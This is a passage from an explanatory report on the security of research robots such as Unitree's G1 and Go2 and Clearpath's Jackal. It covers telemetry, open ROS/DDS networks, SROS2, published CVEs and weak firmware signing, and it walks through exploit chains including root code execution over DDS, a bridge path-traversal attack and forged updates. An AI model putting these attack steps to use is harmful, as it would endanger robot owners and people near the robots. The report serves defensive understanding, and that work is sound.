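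Together, these flaws suggest that someone who controls the hotel's Wi-Fi could carry out an attack without going near the robot. The attacker could intercept the researcher's token and the robot's serial number, release the robot from the researcher's account, and register it to another. The paper supports each step but does not report a test of the whole sequence.

Ownership records have become more important since the audit because Unitree fixed the cloud flaw behind UniBLEed by giving a G1's key only to the account registered as its owner. Nobody has publicly tested whether the G1's ownership also depends on a serial number. If it does, an attacker who took over the registration would also receive the key.

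### What the G1 sends to Unitree

On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of a G1's reports to Unitree's servers. The robot encrypts these reports, so the researchers read each message inside the robot, as its software passed it to the encryption routine. This let them see what the messages contained, not just their size and destination.

The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. Each report contained the battery's voltages, temperatures and charge, the robot's orientation, and the state of every joint motor. It also listed the running services, including those for voice and movement, and the robot's processor, memory and disk use.

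*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) gives a longer account of the same investigation. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two servers, one for status reports and one for software updates. Mayoral-Vilches places both in China's network infrastructure. He found no privacy policy, no request for consent, no way to opt out and no light or sound to show that the robot was sending data. If an owner stopped the reporting program, another program restarted it. The server settings were in an encrypted file.

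Both papers also describe the G1 as a surveillance device. It has microphones, a depth camera, a laser scanner and satellite positioning, and its software includes a library for streaming video to the cloud. But the shorter paper says the researchers could not confirm from their "limited telemetry inspection" that these channels were being used for surveillance. The longer paper's abstract nevertheless lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted.

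The two connections carried too little data during the ten-minute recording to include continuous video or continuous telephone-quality sound. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other. The larger figure averages about 2,500 bits per second (187,378 × 8 ÷ 600). An ordinary digital telephone call needs 64,000 bits per second in each direction, and video needs far more.

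Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the first connection. At that rate, the connection would carry about 77 million bytes in ten minutes, some 400 times the number Mayoral-Vilches counted. The longer paper calls it a "delivery rate", so it may be the speed during a short burst. The figure is not a reliable average, nor is it evidence of a hidden video stream.

Two or three reports of 4.5 kilobytes make up only a small part of the 187,378 bytes, and neither paper explains the rest. The G1's chat service also had a separate connection to another server, which could carry conversation transcripts, and the byte counts do not include it.

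Even the mechanical data may be sensitive. The Czech research institute CIIRC points out in *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* that long records of movement can reveal how people use a robot and how their rooms are laid out. Mayoral-Vilches argues that sending the data without consent breaks European privacy law, though that argument would be much stronger for recorded speech than for motor temperatures.

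The reporting system also had a security weakness. The G1 identifies itself to Unitree's servers with a private key, which Mayoral-Vilches found in a file that every program on the robot could read. He also reports that the login credentials were the same on all devices, so an attacker might use one robot's credentials to read other robots' reports or interfere with their updates. The researchers prepared such a login but, for ethical reasons, did not carry it out, so it is unknown how much access it would give.

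### Praise for the same robot

Mayoral-Vilches gives the G1 a security rating of B+ and credits Unitree with "exceptional security engineering". The robot sets up a new password each time it starts, an improvement on the Go1's fixed one. Its configuration files have an inner layer of encryption tied to the individual machine, which withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. Other protections stopped the researchers from attaching debugging tools to the main control program.

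This praise seems at odds with the report's description of the robot as a Trojan horse. Part of the explanation is that several of the protections defend Unitree's software against the robot's owner. Encrypted settings that stop a thief from copying the design also stop a laboratory from turning off the robot's reports. A robot can therefore score well on these protections and still give its owner little control.

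Mayoral-Vilches works for the security company Alias Robotics, which develops the AI agent that both papers recommend as a defence. This is a reason to rely more on the papers' measurements than on their language about espionage.

### Unitree's reply

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and go online only when a customer sets up and authorises a connection, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company said a connected robot may send "basic product information", such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. It also said it collected no private or sensitive data without authorisation. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) adds that Unitree promised to improve permission management to prevent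 misunderstandings.

"Health status" reasonably describes most of what the researchers captured, though few customers would expect it to include a list of running programs. The argument about consent is less convincing, because giving a robot the Wi-Fi password doesn't mean agreeing to send its maker a report every five minutes. If Mayoral-Vilches is right that the robot has no consent prompt, Unitree could fix this by adding one screen to the app.

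The two sides also disagree about where the data goes. The server settings that Mayoral-Vilches published name one server for China and another as the default. This fits Unitree's claim that it separates Chinese customers from others, but a server's name does not show where the machine is. Who can log in to the server may matter more than its location, since staff in Hangzhou could read data stored in Singapore.

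Nobody has settled the dispute. CIIRC notes that the public evidence comes mainly from the two papers, which share a lead author and a ten-minute recording, so they amount to one observation. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* likewise reports no independent audit of the whole robot that has resolved it. Recording every outgoing connection for several days while people talk and move around the robot would answer most of the questions. The same test would be worth running on a Go2, because the published recording covers only the G1.

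## The open control network: ROS, ROS 2 and DDS

An intruder on a laboratory's network, perhaps using a Wi-Fi password leaked by a Go2's Bluetooth setup, may be able to move a robot without exploiting another flaw. ROS and ROS 2, as most people install them, accept movement commands from any program that can connect. Their designers intended this because it makes research software easy to combine.

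### One movement command

Suppose a researcher drives a Jackal from a laptop. A joystick program on the laptop publishes messages on a topic for velocity commands, and the program that runs the wheels subscribes to that topic. Each message contains a few numbers, such as a forward speed v of 0.5 m/s and a turning rate ω of 0.2 radians per second, which together send the robot round a circle of radius v/ω = 2.5 m. The two programs only have to agree on the topic's name and the message's format, so the researcher can replace the joystick program with a route planner without changing the wheel software.

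The wheel program does not check who sent a message. If a second program publishes on the same topic, the wheel program receives both sets of commands and typically follows the latest one. If an operator sends 10 messages a second and an intruder sends 100, only about 9 per cent of the commands come from the operator. Some robots have a selector that gives a joystick priority over other sources, but on an open network the intruder can publish on the joystick's topic too.

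In ROS 1, programs find each other through a central program called the master. A program that needs camera images gets the publisher's address from the master, then connects to the publisher directly. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) explain that the master accepts every program that connects. They say ROS's designers deliberately left security out because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. Tellex told Brown University (2018) that without a firewall, "anyone can connect to your robot".

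ROS 2 has no master. Programs announce themselves over the local network through DDS, and publishers and subscribers of the same topic then connect. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) notes that DDS by default lets any program join without authentication. The programs need the same domain ID, a number that keeps groups of robots on one network from interfering with each other, but this number is not secret, and many systems leave it at the default of 0.

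### Robots visible from the internet

DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University searched about 3.7 billion internet addresses for ROS masters three times between December 2017 and January 2018. The three searches found 144, 122 and 102 systems, in 28 countries, and more than 70 per cent were on university or research networks. To avoid moving anything by accident, they read only basic information such as the names of topics and settings. Those names suggested that 19, 13 and 12 of the systems were complete robots, with both sensors and motors. Many of the others were simulators or masters with nothing else running, so a stranger could have driven far fewer robots than the number of systems found.

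Two of the exposed robots belonged to the researchers. The researchers had opened a port on a router to operate Baxter, a two-armed research robot, remotely. They didn't close the port when the project ended, so the robot remained reachable for several months. When they tested it from outside, they could send positions for its arms and change the arm controller's settings, which could have made the arms swing unexpectedly.

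The Brown researchers also took over Herb2, a robot at the University of Washington, with its operators' consent. The laboratory had exposed it during an important demonstration. The researchers watched through its camera at 1.5 images a second and made it speak, using code the laboratory had published. Moving its neck was harder because ROS required the exact definition of a message format the laboratory had never released, so they had to ask for it. Standard velocity commands use a public format, so an attacker can send them without this obstacle.

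Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the search three times between September and November 2023 for *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*. The last row of the table is calculated from the first and third.

| | 2017–18 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed ROS 1 systems per scan, on average | 123 | 194 |
| The same without cleaning robots | 123 | 137 |
| Share on research networks | about 70% | about 35% |
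| Approximate number on research networks | 86 | 68 |

Most of the increase came from robot vacuum cleaners, which did not appear in the earlier scans. The number on research networks seems to have fallen slightly. Laboratories may have become more careful or moved to ROS 2, which Chen and colleagues did not scan for.

Each scan also missed many systems. The three scans in 2023 found 381 different systems in total, but only 61 appeared in all three. Research robots often go online for a few hours or days and then go offline, so a laboratory that checks its exposure only once may miss a robot that is exposed on other days.

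The newest comparable figure for DDS is also from 2023. In December of that year, Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues found 708 DDS programs at 233 internet addresses (*Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices*, 2024). Alias Robotics' *Improving the security of Data Distribution Service (DDS) for ROS 2* had earlier reported 643 public DDS services in 34 countries. Neither figure is a count of robots, because DDS also runs in industrial equipment, such as the railway monitoring and control devices that Yaben and colleagues found.

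Of the 708 programs, 167 kept sending data to the researchers' scanner for at least two hours after a single query. An attacker who forged a victim's address on such a query might be able to direct the reply at the victim. Alias Robotics lists flaws in several DDS products that let an attacker flood a device with unwanted traffic by sending a specially made packet. These flaws have severity scores of 8.6.

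To find out whether attackers were looking for exposed robots, Chen and colleagues set up 38 decoy ROS systems on cloud servers around the world in November and December 2023. The decoys received more than 4,000 packets from over 220 addresses, but the researchers identified no malicious scan aimed at ROS. This is reassuring about that period, but the data is now three years old. It is also weak evidence about intruders already on the campus network, where an internet-facing firewall gives no protection.

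### The Jackal and similar wheeled robots

There seems to be no published security audit of the Jackal comparable to Huang and colleagues' work on the Go2, so a laboratory has to judge the robot's exposure mainly from its software.

Clearpath's documentation lists a standard username and password for the Jackal's Ubuntu computer. If the owner never changes them, anyone on the same network can log in, alter the robot's software and read its data. The owner can change the password with an ordinary Ubuntu command. Baxter also had a well-known default login, but DeMarinis and colleagues report that its owners could not change it.

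Older Jackals came with ROS 1. Support for its final version, Noetic, ended in May 2025, so laboratories can no longer count on its developers to fix newly found flaws. Upgrading to ROS 2 restores support, but a default ROS 2 system accepts unauthenticated commands just as ROS 1 does. A program that publishes velocity commands would bypass the short list of functions that GPT-4o could call in the RoboPAIR tests.

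A better-documented case involves wheeled robots from Mobile Industrial Robots. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) describes how the MiR100, MiR200 and other models exposed their ROS systems on every network connection. An intruder could take control of the whole robot by plugging into a wired port, or over Wi-Fi by also exploiting another flaw. The researchers who found the exposure gave it the maximum severity score of 10. They blamed a poor configuration, built on ROS's default packages, that the maker or owner could correct.

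These were finished products, sold for moving goods around factories and hospitals, while a Jackal is a platform for researchers to modify. It is reasonable to expect more protection from the maker of a finished product, but makers of research robots can provide it too. DeMarinis and colleagues report that every PR2, an earlier research robot, came with a preconfigured virtual private network, so remote users had to join through an authorised connection.

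### A Go2 service that ran strangers' programs

On the Go2, an intruder who could send movement commands could also take control of the operating system, because one of the programs listening on the DDS network would install and run new code. The ability to send movement commands does not normally give an intruder that control.

The Go2's phone app lets users build simple routines by joining blocks on the screen. The app turns the blocks into Python and sends the code to the robot. A service on the robot stores the program and links it to a combination of buttons on the handheld controller, which the user presses to run it.

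Laflamme and his colleague Ruikai Peng found that this service also accepted programs sent directly over DDS. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, states that the robot did not authenticate the sender or check its permissions. Anyone on the same network could therefore send any Python program, and the service would run it as root once somebody pressed the buttons. The program stayed linked to the buttons after a restart, so the attacker did not have to be present when somebody pressed them.

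The researchers found this flaw, CVE-2026-27509, two days after their robot arrived. They chose to trigger the attack with a button press on their $400 controller. Needing that press is the attack's main limitation, and a Go2 whose owner has no controller may be harder to attack this way.

The attack worked because the service accepted programs from strangers and ran them with far more privileges than routines such as sitting down and waving need. If Unitree had fixed only the excessive privileges, an intruder could still have made the robot move in unwanted ways but would have had much more trouble replacing its software or installing spyware.

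Firmware 1.1.11 hid the DDS topics on the consumer editions, which stopped the first attack. Laflamme and Peng found another way to reach the same service the day they learned of the change. The phone app stored users' programs in a database without tamper protection, and the robot did not check what the app sent. Someone with access to the phone could alter a saved program and wait for the owner to run it. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* classifies this second flaw, CVE-2026-27510, as a failure to verify where data came from.

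An attacker did not necessarily need the phone, either. Unitree's app has a marketplace where owners share programs, and according to Intruder, which tracks published flaws, a malicious program from the marketplace could run arbitrary code on any robot whose owner imported it. This route seems more serious for a university, because a student looking for an entertaining routine before an open day could unknowingly infect a robot even on a well-isolated network. Unitree told Laflamme that it had since tightened its review of uploaded programs.

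Intruder lists two scores for the second flaw, 6.4 and 8.8. VulnCheck's 6.4 uses version 4.0 of the scoring rules, which separates harm to the flawed system from harm to other systems. VulnCheck recorded no harm to the flawed system and serious harm to others, apparently because it treated the app as the flawed system and the robot as a separate one. The 8.8 uses version 3.1, which does not make that distinction in the same way. The 8.8 is more useful for a laboratory mainly concerned with the robot.

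### The G1's bridge from WebRTC to DDS

Hiding topics from the network also fails to protect them if another program forwards messages to them. On the G1 EDU, the bridge that converts WebRTC phone commands into DDS messages did not authenticate the sender.

VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* credits Laflamme with this finding, CVE-2026-76639. UniBLEed used part of it as an intermediate step, but the flaw also allows a complete attack from the local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes three weaknesses that an attacker can combine. The first two are the open bridge and a fixed encryption key in a file that every program on the robot can read. The third is in the chatbot service, which lets users upload documents for the chatbot to consult but did not make sure that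 uploaded files stayed in their proper folder.

An attacker could therefore place a script in a directory where another service looked for scripts, then use the bridge to restart that service, which ran the script as root. The attack didn't require anyone to press a button, which helps explain why its score is slightly higher than that of the Go2's DDS flaw.

| | CVE-2026-27509 | CVE-2026-27510 | CVE-2026-76639 |
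|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Go2 | Go2 with the Android app | G1 EDU |
| Firmware | 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU | 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | Up to 1.5.2 |
| Attacker's position | Same network | The owner's phone, or the marketplace | Same network |
| What the user must do | Press a button combination | Run the altered or imported program | Nothing |
| Score (CVSS 4.0) | 8.5 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

### Will the EDU edition stay open?

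Based on his exchanges with Unitree, Laflamme reports that the company will probably not fix the first Go2 flaw on the EDU edition "due to the nature and requirements of that offering", though he says this may change. Universities' own programs communicate with the robot over DDS, so hiding the topics, as Unitree did on the Air, would remove much of what these customers paid for.

But developers need only part of the access that the flaw provides. A researcher who studies walking has to send movement commands and read the joint sensors, which does not require the robot to accept a Python program from an unidentified sender and run it as root. An EDU owner can already install software by logging in to the computer. Unitree could keep the movement topics open and require a password chosen by the owner before the program service accepts anything.

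This repair would still leave the movement topics open to an intruder, who could walk the robot into somebody or off a staircase. Closing them requires a way to tell the laboratory's programs from everyone else's.

### How SROS2 closes the network

SROS2 turns on authentication, access control and encryption for ROS 2. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes these as the three main parts of the DDS security standard.

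The laboratory first creates a certificate authority, which is a secret signing key and a matching public certificate. A program can present a document signed with the secret key, and other programs can check the signature with the public certificate. SROS2 uses one authority to confirm a program's identity and another to confirm its permissions. Anyone with the secret keys can admit new programs to the network, so the laboratory should keep those keys off the robot.

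Next, SROS2 creates an enclave for each program or group of programs. An enclave is a folder containing a private key, an identity certificate and permissions. When two programs try to connect, each sends the other a challenge that only the holder of the right private key can answer. A laptop without a certificate from the laboratory's authority fails this check.

The two programs then agree on a new shared secret and use it to encrypt their messages with AES. Unlike Unitree's hard-coded Bluetooth key, a secret taken from one robot would not give access to another laboratory's robots.

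A separate signed governance file sets rules for the whole network. The version SROS2 generates blocks unauthenticated programs and requires encryption on every topic. Programs must still find each other before they can agree on a secret, so an eavesdropper can usually learn the robots' network addresses even when everything else is unreadable.

Finally, the laboratory chooses whether a program without valid credentials can start. Permissive mode starts it with no security, while enforce mode prevents it from starting. Suppose a student mistypes the location of the wheel program's enclave. In permissive mode, the wheel program would start unprotected and accept commands from any other unprotected program on the network. In enforce mode, the robot would stand still until someone corrected the mistake, which is inconvenient but much safer.

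### One permission file, worked through

The simplified example below is for a program that drives a Jackal from a joystick. The real file is in XML, a structured text format.

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The joystick program's identity |
| Valid | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Domain | 0 |
| May publish | Velocity commands |
| May subscribe to | Battery level |
| Everything else | Deny |

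When the joystick program tries to publish a velocity command, the DDS software finds the topic on the list and allows it. If the same program requests camera images, the software finds no matching line and applies the last rule, which denies the request. An intruder who adds "camera images" to the file breaks its signature, so the other programs reject the file.

If an attacker takes over the camera program, they gain its valid identity. But the program's permission file allows it to publish images and not velocity commands, so it cannot drive the robot, whereas any compromised program on an open network could.

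If the attacker takes over the joystick program instead, SROS2 allows every command it sends. The file controls which topics a program may use but not the numbers in the messages, so SROS2 allows a command to drive at 2 m/s towards a person just as it allows one to cross an empty floor at 0.1 m/s. The wheel program, or a guardrail just before it, has to enforce any speed limit.

SROS2 can write most of this file automatically. While the laboratory runs its robot as usual, the tool records which programs use which topics and generates matching permissions. This saves a lot of work, but it also approves whatever was running at the time, which could include an intruder's program or an old test script with access to the wheels. The laboratory should therefore make the recording on an isolated network and read the file before signing it.

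### What still gets past SROS2

Researchers have found weaknesses in SROS2's design as well as in how people use it. Sabouri's survey describes three design flaws that Deng and colleagues reported in 2022. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi (2025), describes further attacks, using simulations with SROS2 turned on.

Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls one program on the system, such as an add-on package from an outside developer. This is realistic, since 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used such packages. They found that a restricted program could start a second one that did not inherit its restrictions. The new program could use a different enclave if the attacker had obtained a copy. In one simulated office they tested, a robot with higher priority could open the doors to private rooms. A less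 privileged robot that obtained the first robot's enclave would gain the same right.

The underlying weakness is that anyone who holds an enclave's files can use it. Xia and colleagues point out that an administrator has no quick way to cancel a stolen enclave. The laboratory must either wait for it to expire or replace the security files on every robot and restart the programs. Short validity periods limit the damage, but the laboratory must then replace the files more often.

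They also found that a subscriber cannot tell which authorised program sent a message, so if one program publishing on a topic is malicious, the subscriber cannot ignore only that program's messages. In another attack, an authorised program read protected data and republished it on an unprotected topic, where anyone could collect it. A laboratory can reduce both problems by keeping its permission lists short.

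Laboratories that still depend on ROS 1 software often connect it to ROS 2 through a bridge, but ROS 1 cannot authenticate programs on its side of the bridge. Xia and colleagues showed that an attacker could start an ordinary ROS 1 program and use the bridge to send messages to topics that SROS2 protected. The ROS 2 team has acknowledged and discussed these findings. The G1's WebRTC bridge has much the same effect. Encrypting the robot's internal DDS messages would not have stopped the attack through the G1's bridge, because the bridge would have encrypted the attacker's messages too.

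SROS2 also gives no protection once an attacker controls the computer it runs on. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) explains that DDS security assumes a secure operating system and does not keep checking whether its own files have changed. The paper demonstrates attacks that spy on the encryption library and alter a settings file. An intruder who gained root access to a Go2 through Bluetooth could copy the private keys.

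SROS2 also does not check whether the contents of a message are true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes this point about sensor data, which SROS2 protects only after it enters the messaging system. Dorzhiev's simulated attack sent false laser readings over an open ROS 2 network, and SROS2 should block such messages when it is enabled. It would not stop a misleading poster, because the robot's own camera program would sign and encrypt the picture correctly.

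Most of these attacks require the attacker to already have some access inside the system. A correctly enforced SROS2 setup remains a strong defence against someone who has only the Wi-Fi password, which is probably the more common case in a university.

### Why laboratories leave it off

Few robotics groups seem to invest much in security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73 per cent of participants thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26 per cent said they had invested at all. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues blame tools that are hard to use as well as a lack of knowledge, so they designed SROS2 to hide most of the details of DDS.

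SROS2 permissions are still easier to maintain on a finished product than in a laboratory. A company can define its permissions once and ship them, but a doctoral student may add three programs in a week, rename a topic and borrow a colleague's laptop, and each change can require new credentials or permissions. When a program receives no data, the student also has to work out whether the cause is a bug or a missing permission. In 2022 SROS2 had no dedicated tool for copying the credential and permission files securely to several robots, so each laboratory had to arrange that itself.

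Researchers also worry that encryption adds delay, which depends mainly on the amount of data. A standard velocity command contains six numbers of 8 bytes each, or 48 bytes, so 50 commands a second come to 2,400 bytes. Uncompressed colour video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second comes to about 27.6 million bytes a second, more than 10,000 times as much. Encrypting the commands should therefore make very little difference, while encrypting video from several cameras could slow a small computer noticeably. A laboratory with this problem could edit the governance file to protect the commands but not the video, if it accepts that others on the network might watch it.

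### SROS2 and Unitree's own services

SROS2 is also hard to use on a Go2 or G1 because a program that requires authentication communicates only with other programs that have it enabled. A laboratory can give certificates to its own programs, but the service that moves the legs is Unitree's. If that service has no certificate, the laboratory's secured programs cannot command it.

The governance file can make exceptions that let unauthenticated programs use particular topics. An exception for movement commands would restore the connection, but it would also give the intruder access again to the topic that most needs protection.

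A working solution may be technically possible, because Unitree uses CycloneDDS, an open-source DDS product that supports the security features, and an EDU owner may be able to change its configuration. However, this would work only if Unitree built its services with those features included, and nobody appears to have published a working setup. Until someone does, laboratories should assume that SROS2 will protect their own programs but not Unitree's.

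Outdated software makes this harder. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 he examined ran ROS 2 Foxy, which lost support in 2023, and a version of CycloneDDS at least three releases behind. A laboratory that upgraded either one itself would risk breaking Unitree's services, and a later firmware update might undo the upgrade.

Newer ROS 2 versions can use Zenoh instead of DDS, and Zenoh became a fully supported option in 2025. Like DDS, Zenoh encrypts connections and checks certificates only if someone configures it to. It does not solve the problem on a Unitree robot, because the robot's services would still use DDS and would need a bridge to communicate with the laboratory's Zenoh programs. The bridge could run on a separate computer that is connected to the robot by cable and accepts only authenticated commands from the laboratory's side. This would protect the robot only if an intruder could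 not bypass that computer through the robot's own Wi-Fi.

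## Firmware updates and owners who unlock their robots

A firmware update replaces a robot's underlying software, including the services that check passwords and the code that keeps it upright. An attacker who gets a robot to install a fake update doesn't need to exploit flaws in its Bluetooth setup, cloud service or DDS network. The main obstacle is the check the robot runs before installing an update, and Unitree's checks have been weak. These weaknesses also help owners who want to change the software on their own robots, so not everyone wants Unitree to fix them.

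### What each kind of check proves

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. The sender and receiver each calculate it, and a mismatch means that the file changed on the way. MD5, a method from the early 1990s, produces a 128-bit checksum from a file of any size. It can be used to detect an incomplete download, but it can't be used to verify who made the file, because the calculation involves no secret. An attacker who alters an update can calculate a new checksum to match. MD5 also has well-known mathematical weaknesses, but a stronger checksum wouldn't prevent this attack, because the attacker could calculate that too.

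The ciphers used for large files are symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts the file. A robot that decrypts its updates must therefore hold the key, and anyone who extracts it can forge an update, just as Unitree's shared Bluetooth key lets strangers forge setup messages.

Digital signatures, which SROS2 uses for its permission files, rely on a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key, and the robot holds the public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. In RSA, a widely used method, suppose the public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. The maker uses a strong checksum to reduce the update to a number h. If h is 5, the signature is s = hᵈ mod n = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14, where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The robot calculates sᵉ mod n = 14³ mod 33 = 5 and compares this with the h it calculates from the update.

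If an attacker changes the update, h changes and 14 is no longer the right signature. Calculating a new signature requires d, which anyone could find in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real systems use an n of more than 600 digits, which no known method can factor in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

A manufacturer can both sign and encrypt its updates, as long as it uses a separate key for each. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), the company signs each software release for its quadruped Spot with a private key used only for signing, and encrypts the release with a different key to make it harder for attackers to study. Someone who extracted the encryption key from a Spot could read the software but could not forge an update.

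### Updates that anyone can make

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail*, Go1 firmware up to the version of 11 May 2022 accepts updates over Wi-Fi or a network cable and verifies only their MD5 checksums. Tenable's *CVE-2025-45467* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 7.1 out of 10, for an attacker on the same network who needs no login and no help from the owner.

Go1 owners also have reason to be wary of official updates. The forum user ranbot reported in *Not working after package update* that a Go1 Edu no longer stood up after an update with the May 2022 package from Unitree's site. The distributor replied that owners should never update a Go1 unless the distributor or Unitree tells them to, because an update can disable the robot. Many Go1s will therefore probably keep their current software.

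Unitree encrypts the update files for its current robots, but Makris worked out how to reproduce the key. The robot calculates the key from a number stored in the update file and constants in its update program. Those constants are the same in every robot of a generation, so anyone who copies them from one robot can unpack, change and repack genuine updates for all the others. The file's MD5 value is labelled a signature in the format's description, but it is only a checksum, which a forger can recalculate.

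AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that the robot cannot tell whether Unitree, an attacker or a hobbyist made an update file. A fake update could permanently disable the robot or install a backdoor that resists later updates. AHA! rates the flaw at 7.8 and suggests fixing it with digital signatures. The flaw appears to affect everything Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026).

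AHA! says that when it published the advisory, there was no publicly documented way to install a false update on a robot without its owner's knowledge. An attacker would need special access to the robot or a second flaw, so this weakness alone is much less dangerous to a laboratory than UniPwn.

The owner's knowledge is a limited safeguard, though, because an owner can knowingly install a file and be wrong about where it came from. Owners of Unitree robots do not always get software through the app. In *recovery mode entrance with jetpack install*, a forum thread about the Go2's additional Nvidia computer, they discuss system images that Unitree had shared through Google Drive. If a student finds what looks like a copy of the robot's firmware on another site, neither the student nor the robot has a signature to check.

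The caveat is also ten months old, and BT6 has since reported that an attacker could forge messages during the Go2's wireless updates. If those messages can direct the robot to a false file, the two flaws together might provide the missing method, but the published account does not settle this.

A key stored inside a product is hard to keep secret. Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering* (2026) reports that Thomas Flayols recovered another firmware key from one of the Go2's motors, which have their own small processors. Unitree had removed the chips' markings, so identifying them required an X-ray machine, but the debugging connection still worked. Flayols has since written a first version of replacement firmware.

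### Secure boot and robots that change hands

An attacker who can write directly to the robot's storage can get around update checks by skipping the update program or replacing the public key it uses. Secure boot deals with this by checking the software every time the robot starts. A small program that the attacker cannot change verifies the signature on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the whole system is running.

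On Spot, the processor board's built-in firmware checks the bootloader and the core of the operating system. The operating system then checks the remaining programs as it reads them from storage, using a tree of checksums. Each checksum covers those below it, so a single signature at the top protects every block of data. A separate security chip releases the key to the robot's encrypted storage only if the startup software matches the version installed at the factory. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the company's warehouse robot.

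Boston Dynamics expects a restart to remove any temporary change to Spot's software, and expects the robot to stop working if someone makes a permanent change. These are the company's claims about its own design, but they are fairly modest. It focused on attackers who have the robot for a limited time, and warns that someone with unlimited time and a stolen Spot might find a way in.

Secure boot would not have prevented UniPwn, because the flawed Bluetooth service would have had a valid signature. The attacker would still have had root access until the next restart, long enough to film a meeting or make the robot hit someone. Secure boot would have stopped the attacker's programs from running again after the restart if the robot also refused to run unsigned scripts from its data storage.

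Huang and colleagues could read and rewrite the Go2's storage, including its recovery partition, over a USB connection on which the robot did not enforce secure boot. The recovery partition normally holds the software for restoring a damaged system. A factory reset relies on software already on the robot, so an attacker who has altered that software can make the reset reinstall a backdoor. Huang and colleagues conclude that a legitimate owner cannot verify what the robot is running.

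A laboratory that lends out a Go2 for a weekend, or buys a used one, has to trust everyone who has had it. The version number in the app doesn't prove that the robot's software is unaltered, because altered software can report any number. In a shared laboratory, a student who graduated two years ago could still have access to the robot's cameras.

The owner can also use the open USB connection to restore the robot without relying on its own reset, by overwriting the entire storage from a trustworthy copy. This would not replace the firmware in the twelve motors. Flayols needed a physical debugging connection to reach a motor's firmware, so tampering there is much less likely than a changed file on the main computer.

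### Why owners unlock their robots

Owners can unlock a cheaper robot to get the programming access that Unitree reserves for the EDU edition. When a customer asked in *Upgrade from Unitree Go1 Pro to Unitree Go1 Edu* how to convert a Pro to an EDU, the distributor passed on Unitree's answer that this was impossible, but added that some owners had done it themselves.

Owners could use the Free Dog SDK, an unofficial programming kit described in Hackaday's *Robodog Goes Free Thanks To Unofficial SDK* (2023). Unitree's own kit worked only with the most expensive models. Free Dog could make a cheaper Go1 walk, turn or do push-ups, and could also set the position or torque of individual limbs. The announcement on the ROS forum, *Low Level hacked support for non EDU Unitree go1 dogs*, called Unitree's restriction "artificial pay for play" and explained that the developers had bypassed an encrypted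 checksum that guarded the low-level commands.

A comment under the Hackaday article later announced an unlock for the Go2 Air and Pro. The unlock and its instructions are hosted by RoboVerse, an online community that develops software for Unitree robots and reverse-engineers the existing software. Laflamme and Peng prepared their Go2 with RoboVerse's help, using a member's recovery script to install firmware 1.1.7, which is vulnerable to UniPwn.

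An attacker could use the same method. The old firmware came from Unitree, so even a valid signature would not have made it safe. A robot also has to refuse genuine versions older than its last important fix. Huang and colleagues recommend this measure, called anti-rollback protection, for the Go2. It would have prevented Laflamme and Peng from using their method, and a thief from reintroducing the UniPwn vulnerability on an updated robot.

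Some of the people who unlock these robots also expose their security flaws. The Free Dog SDK is published from the account Bin4ry, which AHA! identifies as Makris, who later helped expose the Go1's remote-access tunnel and UniPwn. Unitree restricted programming to expensive editions, which gave skilled owners a reason to take the robots apart, and this is partly why its customers know about several serious flaws.

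Unlocking also has drawbacks for owners. Official updates tend to undo it. Valetudo's *Cloud replacement for vacuum robots enabling local-only operation* warns its users, who unlock robot vacuum cleaners, that they must wait for the community to adapt each new firmware version, and that adapting it may be impossible. If an owner keeps a Go2 on firmware 1.1.7 to preserve the unlock, the robot remains exposed to UniPwn and both of the flaws that Laflamme and Peng found. It will not get the patches that Unitree says version 1.1.13 contains.

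Some restrictions are about safety rather than price. A program that sets joint torques directly can bypass the software that keeps the robot balanced. Qu and colleagues unlocked movements on the G1 Air that Unitree had disabled. Unitree may have disabled some of them to sell a more expensive edition and others because they are dangerous, and an unlock can enable both kinds. In its manual for the Go2 Air and Pro, Unitree asks users to refrain from "dangerous modifications", which seems reasonable if it means changes that could hurt people.

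### What locked software costs a laboratory

Locked firmware makes the most sense for a fleet. A company with fifty robots wants all of them to run the same tested software and gains little from letting a night guard alter one. A research laboratory is more likely to need to inspect the firmware.

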